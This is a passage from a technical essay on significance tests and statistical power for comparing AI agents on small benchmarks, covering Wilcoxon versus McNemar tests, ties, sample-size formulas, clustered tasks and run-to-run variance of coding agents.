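Other researchers have recommended the Wilcoxon test for comparing search systems. Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared it with four alternatives on simulated scores, and Urbano reports that its error rate stayed close to the nominal rate. Urbano's plausible explanation is that they simulated equally good systems by drawing both systems' scores from the same model, which made the systems interchangeable and the differences symmetric. Those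 results support using the test to check whether two agents differ in any way, but they provide little evidence about how it performs when agents have equal averages and different strengths.

Urbano also reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that only about half mentioned the symmetry assumption. Many present the Wilcoxon test simply as the alternative to the t-test for non-normal data. Skewness is one of the most visible signs of non-normality, so researchers who follow this advice end up using the Wilcoxon test when it is least reliable for comparing means.

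### Tasks on which both agents score zero

The calculation for the eight discordant tasks left out the 72 zero differences, as Wilcoxon recommended. McGill University's *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)* gives a practical reason. If the zeros stayed in, analysts would have to model how many there are and use a different table of critical values for each number of zeros. This mattered more when people used printed tables. A computer can now hold the zeros fixed and enumerate the signs of the other differences.

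Course notes from the University of Minnesota accept the practice for this test but express some unease about deliberately ignoring data that favour the null hypothesis. The statistician John Pratt described a more specific problem in 1959. Suppose the one loss in the running example is the largest of the eight differences, which gives a p-value of 0.195. If the new agent now does very slightly worse on one of the tied tasks, the p-value falls to 0.164. The evidence for the new agent looks stronger even though it has done worse, because the tiny loss takes rank 1 and raises the rank of every gain.

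Pratt's solution is to rank the zeros with the other differences before dropping them. With 72 zeros, the eight nonzero differences get ranks 73 to 80 instead of 1 to 8. The extra loss raises the p-value from 0.070 to 0.117, as it should.

The new ranks are all nearly equal, so the largest difference now counts only 1.1 times as much as the smallest, instead of eight times. Any two losses have a rank sum of at least 147, which exceeds the maximum of 80 for a single loss, so the result depends first on the number of losses, and their sizes mainly break ties. The method is now almost a sign test, which counts only wins and losses and is the same calculation as the exact McNemar test.

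| Rank of the single loss among the eight | Zeros dropped first | Pratt's method, 72 zeros | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.195 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

SciPy drops the zeros by default. Its documentation describes Pratt's method as more conservative, which is not true of any case in the table but can be true when the losses are small but numerous. For example, with six gains and two losses, where the losses are the two smallest nonzero differences, the p-value is 0.039 when the zeros are dropped and 0.078 with Pratt's method.

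*On Methods of Handling Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test* (Conover, 1973) compared the two methods in large samples and found that each was more efficient in some situations. The statistics program JMP uses Pratt's method, so two researchers who analyze the same data in different programs with default settings can get quite different p-values. Papers should state how they treated zeros and how many there were, particularly when most tasks show no difference.

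Pratt's method does not fix the problem with unequal shapes. In the example where both agents have a 5% success rate, it raises the z statistic from 3.1 to 4.2 because it gives even more weight to the number of tasks on which the new agent did better.

### Ties between repeated runs

With three runs per agent, non-zero differences can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in either direction, so many tasks have tied differences. Tied differences each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose 20 tasks have a difference of 1/3 and one task has a difference of 1. The 20 tied tasks each get rank 10.5 and the other task gets rank 21. A task that changes from never solved to always solved therefore counts twice as much in the test as one with a single extra success, but three times as much in the success rate. If the remaining 59 tasks have a difference of zero, Pratt's method reduces the test's ratio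 from 2 to about 1.15.

Ties also change the null distribution, so the standard tables are slightly wrong. In a University of Minnesota notes example with 12 differences, ignoring this change gives a one-sided p-value of 0.039, while enumerating all 4,096 combinations of signs gives 0.033. When any differences are tied or zero, SciPy by default enumerates the combinations if there are at most 13 differences and otherwise uses a normal approximation.

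Rounding errors can also split ties. In floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 2/3 comes out slightly larger than 1/3, so a program may give the two differences separate ranks. SciPy's documentation has an example with four pairs in which such an error changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Researchers can avoid this by using the number of successful runs (0, 1, 2 or 3) instead of the share.

### Why pass or fail data lead back to McNemar's test

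When each agent attempts every task once and either passes or fails, all the non-zero differences have the same size. The Wilcoxon test with a correction for ties then gives the same z statistic as the asymptotic McNemar test. To see why, let b be the number of tasks that only the new agent solves, c the number that only the baseline solves, and m = b + c.

All m differences are tied, so each gets the same rank, r = (m + 1)/2. The rank sum of the gains is br. Under the null hypothesis, each difference adds either r or nothing to this sum with equal probability, so it contributes an average of r/2 and a variance of r²/4. The whole sum has a mean of mr/2 and a variance of mr²/4. Therefore

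z = (br − mr/2) / (r√m / 2) = (2b − m) / √m = (b − c) / √(b + c).

This is McNemar's formula. The rank r cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the zeros were dropped before or after ranking. Textbooks usually write the tie-corrected variance as

m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/24 − (m³ − m)/48,

which simplifies to m(m + 1)²/16, or mr²/4 again.

In the running example, r is 4.5, the rank sums are 31.5 and 4.5, and z = 13.5/6.36 = 2.12. The p-value is 0.034, the same as in the asymptotic McNemar test. Without the correction for ties, the p-value would be 0.059. Enumerating the signs gives a p-value of 0.070, the same as in the exact McNemar test.

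On single pass or fail runs, all non-zero differences have the same size, so the Wilcoxon test is equivalent to McNemar's test. A mean difference of zero then implies symmetry, which avoids the problem with means. Researchers should still check whether their software computes an exact or an approximate p-value. With 80 differences and many ties, SciPy defaults to the approximation and would report 0.034 without warning that the exact p-value is twice as large.

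### Testing the mean

Most comparisons of agents report a mean, such as a success rate or an average cost per task. Several tests use the mean difference directly. The table shows results from these tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test for the invented set of 100 tasks, where the new agent gains 0.05 on 80 tasks and loses 0.60 on the other 20.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Does the new agent win on more tasks than it loses? | Favours the new agent, p below 0.000001 |
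| Wilcoxon test | Are the differences symmetric about zero? | Favours the new agent, p = 0.009 |
| Sign-flip permutation test on the mean | How often would randomly swapping the agents' names on each task give a mean this far from zero? | Favours the baseline, p = 0.003 |
| Paired t-test | Is the mean difference zero in the population of tasks? | Favours the baseline, p = 0.003 |
| Paired bootstrap | How much would the mean vary between samples of tasks? | 95% interval from −0.13 to −0.03 |

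These results do not contradict each other. The new agent is slightly better on most tasks and worse on average.

The Wilcoxon statistic is easier to interpret in terms of pairs of tasks. The rank sum of the gains is the number of pairs whose two differences add up to more than zero, where each task also pairs with itself and a total of exactly zero counts as half. In the ten-task example, 36 of the 55 pairs have a positive total. The test's accompanying estimate is found by averaging the two differences in each pair and taking the median across all 55 pairs. Here it is +0.05, which would mislead anyone interested in the average score.

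The sign-flip permutation test keeps the size of each difference and flips its sign at random, then counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For pass or fail data, enumerating every combination of signs gives the exact McNemar test again. The permutation test's exact guarantee requires interchangeable agents, as the Wilcoxon test's does, although Parapar and colleagues describe the permutation test as free of mathematical assumptions. In large samples, it also works for agents that only have equal means, because the flipped means then vary about as much as the real one would. In the example where both success rates are 5%, the mean difference is zero and the p-value is 1.

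*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) compared these five methods using more than 500 million p-values from simulated search results. The t-test and the permutation test kept very close to the intended error rate. The sign and Wilcoxon tests were unreliable for comparing means, especially in large samples. A version of the bootstrap gave p-values that were too small, which increased its power but also produced more false positives.

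The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when the baseline success rate is low. For 80 tasks, it repeatedly draws 80 with replacement and records the mean difference each time. Suppose the new agent wins four tasks and loses none. A resample leaves out all four wins only 1.7% of the time, so a 95% percentile interval lies entirely above zero, yet the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. Resampling cannot produce losses that are absent from the original data, and four wins are too few to show that losses are rare.

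The t-test also gives p-values that are too small when only a few differences are non-zero. In the running example it gives t = 2.17 and p = 0.033, close to the result of the asymptotic McNemar test. Kotawala recommends a paired t-test or a paired bootstrap for graded scores. This is reasonable for the leaderboards in that study, which have thousands of questions, but less so for 80 tasks where 72 of the differences are zero.

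For a claim about average performance, the sign-flip test on the mean is the best default on a small benchmark. A t-test gives nearly the same answer when many tasks have non-zero differences. Some uncertainty remains about the sign-flip test on small, very skewed samples, because Urbano applied deliberate skewness only to the t-test and the Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test is more useful when the differences are roughly symmetric but heavy-tailed. It then often has more power than the t-test, because a few extreme tasks inflate the t-test's standard error.

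### Costs and pass rates in a coding-agent ablation

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) chose the Wilcoxon test for their July ablation of coding agents, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, because the data had heavy tails. They asked whether an agent becomes cheaper if it can act only by running code. They tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with three sets of tools: the default tools, a command line with limited extras, and a single tool for executing code. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, three times with each set of tools. They averaged the three runs of each task and compared the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two.

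They preferred the Wilcoxon test to the t-test because a few extreme SWE-bench tasks accounted for most of the variance, while they considered the direction of the median clear in every comparison.

| Tasks and agent | Tasks on which code-only was cheaper | Change in mean cost | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 85 of 93 | −24.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Computation, Codex | 48 of 93 | −6.7% | 0.25 |
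| SWE-bench, Claude Code | 44 of 100 | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench, Codex | 76 of 100 | −19.9% | below 0.0001 |

The two significant savings are convincing because code-only was cheaper on a large majority of tasks as well as on average, so the choice of test hardly matters. In the other two comparisons, the direction of the median difference is unclear. Assuming no exact ties in cost, a sign test gives p-values of about 0.84 for 48 of 93 tasks and 0.27 for 44 of 100 tasks.

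The case for ranks is weakest for Claude Code on SWE-bench, where the cost differences are skewed as well as heavy-tailed. On a quarter of the tasks, code-only cost at least $0.097 more per run, and on the worst task it cost $2.33 more. Input tokens rose by 26.0% on average, but the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.75 because the ranks of the increases and decreases nearly balanced. That p-value does not show that the average increase was due to chance, and the total cost of running all 100 tasks depends on the average.

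On the 49 tasks that the agent usually solved with every set of tools, the cost increase shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the extra cost came from long, unsuccessful runs. Ranking reduces the weight of these runs. They could account for most of the cost when an agent fails nearly every task, so a test on the mean would be more relevant. Researchers could also report a Wilcoxon test to describe how widespread the increase was.

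For pass rates, Yang and colleagues describe the Wilcoxon test as an analogue of McNemar's test that takes the three runs into account. This description is exact with one run per task. With three runs, the test compares the ranked differences, which may not agree with the difference in pass rates. For Claude Code on the computation tasks, the pass rates were identical, so a test on the mean would have given a p-value of 1, but the Wilcoxon test gave 0.74.

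They found no significant difference in pass rates in any of the four comparisons and concluded that the choice of tools does not affect what the agents can solve. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because on most tasks all nine runs passed or all nine failed, so the difference was zero. At most 9 computation tasks and 26 SWE-bench tasks could have had a non-zero difference for Claude Code, and at most 5 and 21 for Codex.

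Codex had only five non-zero differences on the computation tasks. With so few, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625 for both the exact Wilcoxon test and the exact McNemar test, so the Wilcoxon test could not have found a significant difference. The code-only version solved seven more runs than the other version on these tasks, a gain of 2.5 percentage points with a reported p-value of 0.10.

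## Power on small benchmarks with low success rates

The number of tasks a comparison needs depends on the size of the gain, how often the agents disagree, and how much risk of missing a real gain the researchers accept. On each task, the difference between the agents is +1 if only the new agent solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. Let δ be the true mean of this difference, which is the true gain, and σ² its variance. With N independent tasks, the observed gain has mean δ and standard error σ/√N.

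A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% power, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So δ must equal 2.80 σ/√N, which gives

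N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 σ² / δ².

Here α is the significance level, β is the accepted probability of missing the gain, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Solving the formula for the gain gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.80 σ/√N for a benchmark of fixed size.

The squared difference is 1 on every discordant task and 0 on every concordant one, so its average is the share of discordant tasks, d. The variance is therefore σ² = d − δ². *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) leaves out the small δ² term and writes the minimum detectable effect as 2.80 √(d/N). The minimum detectable effect therefore varies between pairs of systems on the same benchmark. In that study, a gain of 3.0 points between systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that disagreed more often.

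### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose that the two agents' outcomes are independent, so that knowing which tasks one agent solved says nothing about the other. For success rates of 5% and 10%, d is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14, and σ² is 0.1375. The formula then gives these numbers of tasks for 80% power:

| Baseline | New agent | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
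| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 100% | 430 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 10% | 1,560 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 points | 10% | 31,200 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 points | 1% | 157,000 |

A low baseline makes a given absolute gain easier to detect, because two agents that fail nearly every task cannot disagree often, which makes the measured difference between them less noisy. However, a given relative gain becomes much harder to detect. Detecting a 10% relative gain takes 20 times as many tasks at a 5% baseline as at a 50% baseline. When success rates are small, halving the baseline roughly doubles the number of tasks needed to detect the same relative gain.

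The advantage of a low baseline for detecting absolute gains depends on how much the agents' successes overlap. For rates of 5% and 10%, the share of discordant tasks ranges from 5%, if the new agent solves everything the baseline solves, to 15%, if they have no successes in common. The formula then gives a required sample of between 150 and 463 tasks. For rates of 50% and 55%, the range is from 150 to almost 3,000. A low baseline therefore reduces the maximum number of tasks needed but not the minimum, which is the same in both cases because the new agent wins 5% of the tasks and loses none.

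### Too few wins for a normal curve

In that best case, the exact McNemar test needs 157 tasks for 80% power, so the formula's answer of 150 is nearly right. The formula is much less accurate on smaller benchmarks. With 80 tasks, it predicts 54% power, but the exact test has only 21%, because the new agent wins four tasks on average and needs six for a significant result.

Much of the discrepancy comes from which version of the test is used. In the same situation, the mid-p test requires five wins for significance and has 37% power, while the asymptotic test requires four and has 57%. The formula predicts the asymptotic test's power quite well, so a researcher who plans with it and then reports an exact test will have far less power than planned.

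Exact power is easy to calculate. For each possible number of wins and losses, one checks whether the test would be significant, then adds up the probabilities of the significant results. This table gives the power of the exact test for four true differences:

| True success rates | 50 tasks | 80 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10%, new agent loses no tasks | 4% | 21% | 38% | over 99% |
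| 5% and 10%, independent outcomes | 7% | 14% | 19% | 83% |
| 5% and 12.5%, wins and losses as common as in the running example | 17% | 44% | 59% | over 99% |
| 50% and 55%, independent outcomes | 5% | 7% | 8% | 33% |

On 50 or 80 tasks, each of these comparisons has less than a 50% chance of a significant result. The third row assumes that the running example's observed rates are the true ones, with the new agent winning 8.75% of tasks and losing 1.25%. Mid-p would raise its power on 80 tasks from 44% to 57% without extra runs. Even 500 tasks are far too few to detect a small relative gain. For independent agents with success rates of 5% and 5.5%, the exact test has about 5% power at that size.

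Overlap between the agents usually increases power, but on 50 tasks the first row has less power than the second. In the first row, the agent loses no tasks but wins only 2.5 on average, well below the six it needs for significance. With independent outcomes, as in the second row, it wins 4.75 on average and has a better chance of reaching significance despite some losses.

Software can do this calculation but may not do so by default. The R function in Ekstrom's *Power Calculations for Exact and Asymptotic McNemar Test* uses a normal approximation unless the user asks for an exact method. It also rejects a loss rate of zero, so users cannot enter the best case directly. Fay describes another R function that needs only the two discordant probabilities and the number of tasks. With wins on 50% of tasks and losses on 30%, it gives a power of 57% for 100 tasks, close to the formula's 63%. The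 formula is much more accurate in this example because the agents disagree on about 80 tasks instead of four.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make a similar point about confidence intervals. In their simulations of a single model on 100 questions, intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Their paired intervals also did poorly on small benchmarks. They drew success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so few simulations tested rates around 5%.

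### Significant results and detectable effects

The smallest observed gain that would be significant is smaller than the smallest true gain that a design can reliably detect. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested ways of making a language model reconsider its answers on 60 tasks. The smallest gain that would be significant is six wins without a loss, or 10 points, so Sethi calls 10 points the minimum detectable effect and describes smaller effects as unreachable. But the paper reports a power of only 56% for a true gain of 10 points, and 7.9% for a true gain of 5 points, which means that even a 5-point gain would occasionally be detected. For 80% power on 60 tasks, the true gain would have to be about 13 points.

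On the 80 tasks of the running example, the minimum detectable effect is about 9.7 percentage points if the new agent solves every task the baseline solves. With a baseline success rate of 5%, the new agent would have to reach nearly 15%. If the two agents' outcomes are independent, the formula gives about 14 points, and the exact test would require a somewhat larger difference.

Sethi also found that even a perfect method could not have achieved a p-value below 0.125. The baseline model had answered 56 of 60 maths problems correctly, so a method that only corrects mistakes could win at most four tasks. Sethi recommends counting the baseline's errors before running such an experiment, and admits not doing so in time.

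A low baseline leaves less room to detect a decline than an improvement, because the agent has few successes to lose. If a researcher removes a component from an agent that solves 4 of 80 tasks, and the agent then solves none, the two-sided exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Tasks that the full agent often solves are better for testing whether a component matters.

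Formulas based on the disagreement rate can also produce impossible answers. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, gives the smallest detectable difference as 3.42 √(d/N) for a disagreement rate d on N items, using a stricter 1% significance level. Two systems' success rates cannot differ by more than the systems' disagreement rate, but the table lists 3.3 points for systems that disagree on 3% of all items, and 33.5 points for systems that disagree on 25% of the 26 items available for a single language. These entries mean that no possible difference would be detectable with 80% power at that disagreement rate. *PolyRoute*'s decision not to rank systems by language is therefore even better justified than its table suggests.

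The same reasoning gives a minimum number of disagreements for planning. The difference is largest when every disagreement favours the same agent, which makes δ equal to d. In that case, 80% power at the 5% level requires the expected number of disagreements, N × d, to be about 7.85. Researchers who expect fewer than eight disagreements therefore do not have 80% power to detect a gain of any size.

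*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authority, calculates the exact test's sensitivity for each number of disagreements instead of using the normal approximation. With 45 paired scenarios, the minimum detectable effect is 18.5 points if the systems disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45. If those 45 disagreements split almost evenly, the 95% margin of error is about ±29 points, so a true difference of 20 points would remain quite plausible. The paper's claim that a small observed difference among many disagreements reflects a small or absent effect, not a lack of sensitivity, is therefore too strong.

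### Simulation and agreement between models

Card and colleagues proposed simulation as a general way to calculate power in 2020, when few language researchers calculated it at all. The method works for any test, provided the researcher can describe how the data might arise:

1. Choose the number of tasks, the true gain and the share of tasks on which the models agree.
2. Draw a complete set of results from those probabilities.
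3. Run the planned significance test and record the gain and the p-value.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of results that are significant and favour the model that is really better.

In one worked example, a new model is 2 percentage points better than the old one on 500 questions, and the models agree on 90% of them. The new model therefore does better on 6% of the questions and worse on 4%. The power to detect this difference is only about 25%. It rises to nearly 80% with 2,000 questions, or with 500 questions if either the improvement is 4 points or the models agree on 97.5% of questions.

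Agreement matters so much because, for the same 2-point gain, higher agreement means fewer losses as well as fewer wins. At 90% agreement, the new model averages 30 wins and 20 losses. At 97.5%, it averages about 11 wins and one loss, which is much stronger evidence that it is better.

Researchers seldom know the agreement rate in advance. Card and colleagues found that validation data predicted it on one question-answering leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.99 between validation and test results. For benchmarks without such data, they fitted a regression that predicted agreement from the weaker model's accuracy and the gap between the models. They then estimated minimum detectable effects for several language-understanding benchmarks. On the three smallest, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. On a test of 147 items, for example, the average claimed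 improvement was 1.7 points and the minimum detectable effect was 5.3 points.

Their regression is unsuitable for agents with low success rates. For rates of 5% and 10%, it predicts agreement on about 42% of tasks, but two such agents must agree on at least 85%, because together they solve at most 15% and both fail the rest. The regression came from models with high accuracy, where agreement rises with accuracy, whereas near zero agreement rises as accuracy falls.

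A pilot experiment is a better source of the disagreement rates needed to calculate power. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) used an initial study of security agents to estimate how often an intervention and a placebo would lead to different outcomes, and in which direction. It used those estimates to plan the main experiment, checked the normal approximation by exact enumeration, and excluded the pilot results from the final analysis. The runs in each pair shared a random seed, so the power calculation applied more to further runs of the chosen tasks than to new tasks. When the baseline success rate is low, a small pilot may contain no disagreements, so researchers should calculate power for a range of disagreement rates rather than a single estimate.

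### Resolution on public leaderboards

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to published leaderboards. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated N*, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The resolution ratio is q = N/N*, where N is the actual number of questions. A pair with q below 1 is "unresolved".

The running example has 80 tasks, but the formula requires about 132, so q is 0.61. Under the same normal approximation, q equals z²/7.85, so a pair is resolved only if z is at least 2.80, whereas statistical significance requires only 1.96. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, a comparison of two neighbouring models had an exact p-value of 0.008 but was unresolved because N* was 13,086. A low q means that an experiment of the same size could easily miss a gap as large as the one observed, not that the two models are equally good.

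Kotawala compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gave 40 pairs. The 11 unresolved pairs were all seven with gaps of at most 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. To check the sample-size formula, Kotawala repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size from three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, as intended.

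A second check compared five tests on simulated results: the asymptotic, exact, mid-p and continuity-corrected McNemar tests, and a paired bootstrap. Their false alarm rates were all within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. Where the formula predicted 80% power, the exact and continuity-corrected tests had a median power of 76%, and the other three had 79%.

These simulations used success rates from 50% to 90% and 500 questions, so they do not show that the formula works on small benchmarks with low success rates. Because the tests treat passes and failures symmetrically, the results for 90% also apply to 10%, but 500 questions still produce dozens of disagreements at that rate, compared with eight in the running example. Fagerland and colleagues calculated power for smaller samples, but their lowest starting rate was 10% and their smallest gain was 10 percentage points.

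### A factor of two in the calculator

Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives about half the number of questions needed. A researcher with only a calculator for independent samples might multiply its answer for one model by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' outcomes. With success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct answer is 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and R's `pwr.2p.test` each return 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The result is always too small by a factor of about two when the success rates are close, because the calculation includes only one model's variance. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this error.

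The warning about the variance is correct, but blaming the tools seems wrong. An independent comparison with 736 questions per model would have only about 51% power, so 736 is too few for 80% power. The formula in R's function includes both variances and gives 1,471. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. This shortcut fails if the starting number comes from a formula for comparing one model with a fixed success rate. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the variance of the paired difference, or by simulating a few thousand experiments at the recommended size.

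### Many comparisons

Testing many pairs raises the required number of tasks further. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For Kotawala's 40 pairs, this multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11 and increases unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. Leaderboards can also lead to repeated testing as results arrive. A method that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the data required about twice as many questions as a single planned test. Among the top ten models on the 12,032-question benchmark, it left five of the nine gaps between neighbouring models unresolved, compared with four for the single test.

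In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) found a similar problem on a benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons between nine models, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, and these three ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only each model's overall accuracy and treated the models as independent, so more gaps might well have been significant in a paired analysis.

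Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power more when wins are scarce. With ten comparisons, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.5%, and the exact test then needs nine wins without a loss instead of six. Nine wins on an 80-task benchmark is an observed gain of more than 11 percentage points. Researchers with a small benchmark should choose one or two comparisons that matter and describe the others as exploratory.

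### Related tasks

All these calculations assume independent tasks. If tasks come in groups, such as bugs from the same software project, a common correction multiplies the required number by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of tasks per group and ρ is now the correlation between differences within a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives two examples for a correlation of 0.1. Groups of ten have a design effect of 1.9, and groups of 25 have one of 3.4, so only 29% of the nominal sample size remains. If the 80 tasks in the running example came from ten projects with eight tasks each, the same correlation would make them worth about 47 independent tasks.

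The relevant correlation is between the differences in the agents' scores, not between the scores themselves. Some projects may be hard for both agents without affecting the comparison, but grouping matters when the new agent's advantage is concentrated in certain projects. The correction is only approximate when there are few wins, because it adjusts a variance and does not recover the exact distribution of the wins.

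Even a tiny correlation can matter when groups are large. In Kotawala's reanalysis of the 12,032 questions, grouped by subject, the median correlation was only 0.001, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5.

The rise from four to six unresolved neighbouring pairs depends on how the questions are grouped. Kotawala found five unresolved pairs after splitting every subject in half, and nine after grouping questions by difficulty. Random groups gave the original four, as expected. With only 14 subjects, the correlations were also uncertain, but five or six pairs stayed unresolved in 99.9% of resamples of the subjects.

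Repeated runs create the same problem if researchers count every run as a new pair. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 tasks 13 times, giving 468 pairs per model. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the 36 tasks. The paper acknowledges that its original power calculation was for the number of pairs and that no calculation was done for the number of tasks.

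*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) stated its power in advance and ruled out adding samples after seeing results. Its main comparison had 144 pairs, which gave 80% power to detect a difference of about 12 points. But these pairs came from 48 tasks, each tested under three kinds of threat. If the differences on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.6 and the detectable difference would rise to about 15 points.

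Groups also matter when researchers save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed results to find how many tasks it takes to reach the full benchmark's verdict. A partial run had to give few wrong verdicts, cover groups such as software repositories in proportion, and leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. When any lead counted as a win, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, which tests app use, and 25% on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and even 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite.

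These percentages describe recovering the verdict on a fixed set of tasks, not statistical power for new tasks. If the full benchmark has 20% power, a partial run may reproduce a verdict that another set of tasks would overturn.

### Power calculated from the observed gain

An experiment's power depends on the true gain, which is unknown, so putting the observed gain into the power formula afterward does not show whether the experiment was large enough. For the running example, doing so gives 59% by the formula or 44% for the exact test, neither of which is the experiment's actual power.

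Power calculated in this way also gives no information beyond the p-value. In the normal approximation, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and observed power rises as the p-value falls. So the experiment always looks too small when the result is non-significant and large enough when it is highly significant. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* makes the same point about comparing an observed effect with its minimum detectable effect.

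The required sample size is very sensitive to errors in the observed gain. If the true gain in the running example were half as large, 3.75 points, and the agents still disagreed on 10% of tasks, the formula would require 550 tasks instead of 132. The risk of choosing too few tasks is greatest when researchers plan a follow-up because the first result was significant, since significant gains from small experiments tend to be overestimates.

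Kotawala recognizes this problem and presents the resolution ratio as a description of a benchmark, not as evidence for or against a ranking. But the ratio still depends on the observed gap. When Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs, four remained clearly unresolved. For the other three, the interval for N* included the actual number of questions.

A useful power calculation starts from the smallest gain that would matter in practice. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends stating the detectable effect before comparing compressed language models with the originals, and the advice also applies to agents. A team that wants to detect a 5-point gain over a 5% baseline can work out beforehand that, on 80 tasks, the exact test would miss it about four times in five, even if the new agent never lost a task that the baseline solved. The team can then find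 more tasks, switch to the mid-p test, or decide to test only for a much larger gain.

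## What experiments with repeated runs show

A team that cannot find more tasks can still run its agents more times on the tasks it has. How much this helps depends on how often the agents' results change from run to run. Measuring this variation requires experiments that repeat whole evaluations.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested each of three open models with each of two scaffolds at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

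The gap between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations. The standard deviation between evaluations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Many published improvements are about 2 to 3 points, but at the median standard deviation, two single evaluations of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time and by more than 3 points about 16% of the time.

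At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely token, so in theory it should repeat itself exactly. In practice, small rounding differences in the software that runs the model still change some tokens. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Compared with the normal temperature, it was higher for four of the six combinations and the same for the other two. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that it always exceeded 1.5 points at temperature 0, but this holds for only three of the six.)

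A single different token can change the outcome of a long run. On one task from the Django project, two runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. The first run then continued with "Let me search", and its first command looked in a single file. The second continued with "Let me check", and its first command looked in a whole directory. Only the second run solved the task.

Temperature 0 also changed some agents' success rates. One model's rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% under one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% under the other. A researcher who lowers the temperature to reduce noise may therefore also change the success rate they are trying to measure.

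Newer agents also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time saved. Over three evaluations, the standard deviation of the score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. Some of this variation came from the scoring, since rescoring the same finished programs gave a standard deviation of about 1.5 points because of timing noise and the fresh random inputs used in many tests.

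None of the coding agents in the larger experiment had a success rate below 16%. For a weaker agent, the maximum standard deviation between evaluations is smaller in percentage points. If an agent has a 5% success rate on 80 tasks, the standard deviation is at most 2.4 points, which it reaches when the agent has the same 5% chance on every task. But 2.4 points is about half of the agent's success rate, so any relative gain over such a baseline would be very unstable.

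### Runs needed on a fixed set of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many evaluations of each agent would be enough to detect a given gain. They treat the score of each whole evaluation as one data point. If these scores have standard deviation σ and the true gain is Δ, then 80% power at the 5% level requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

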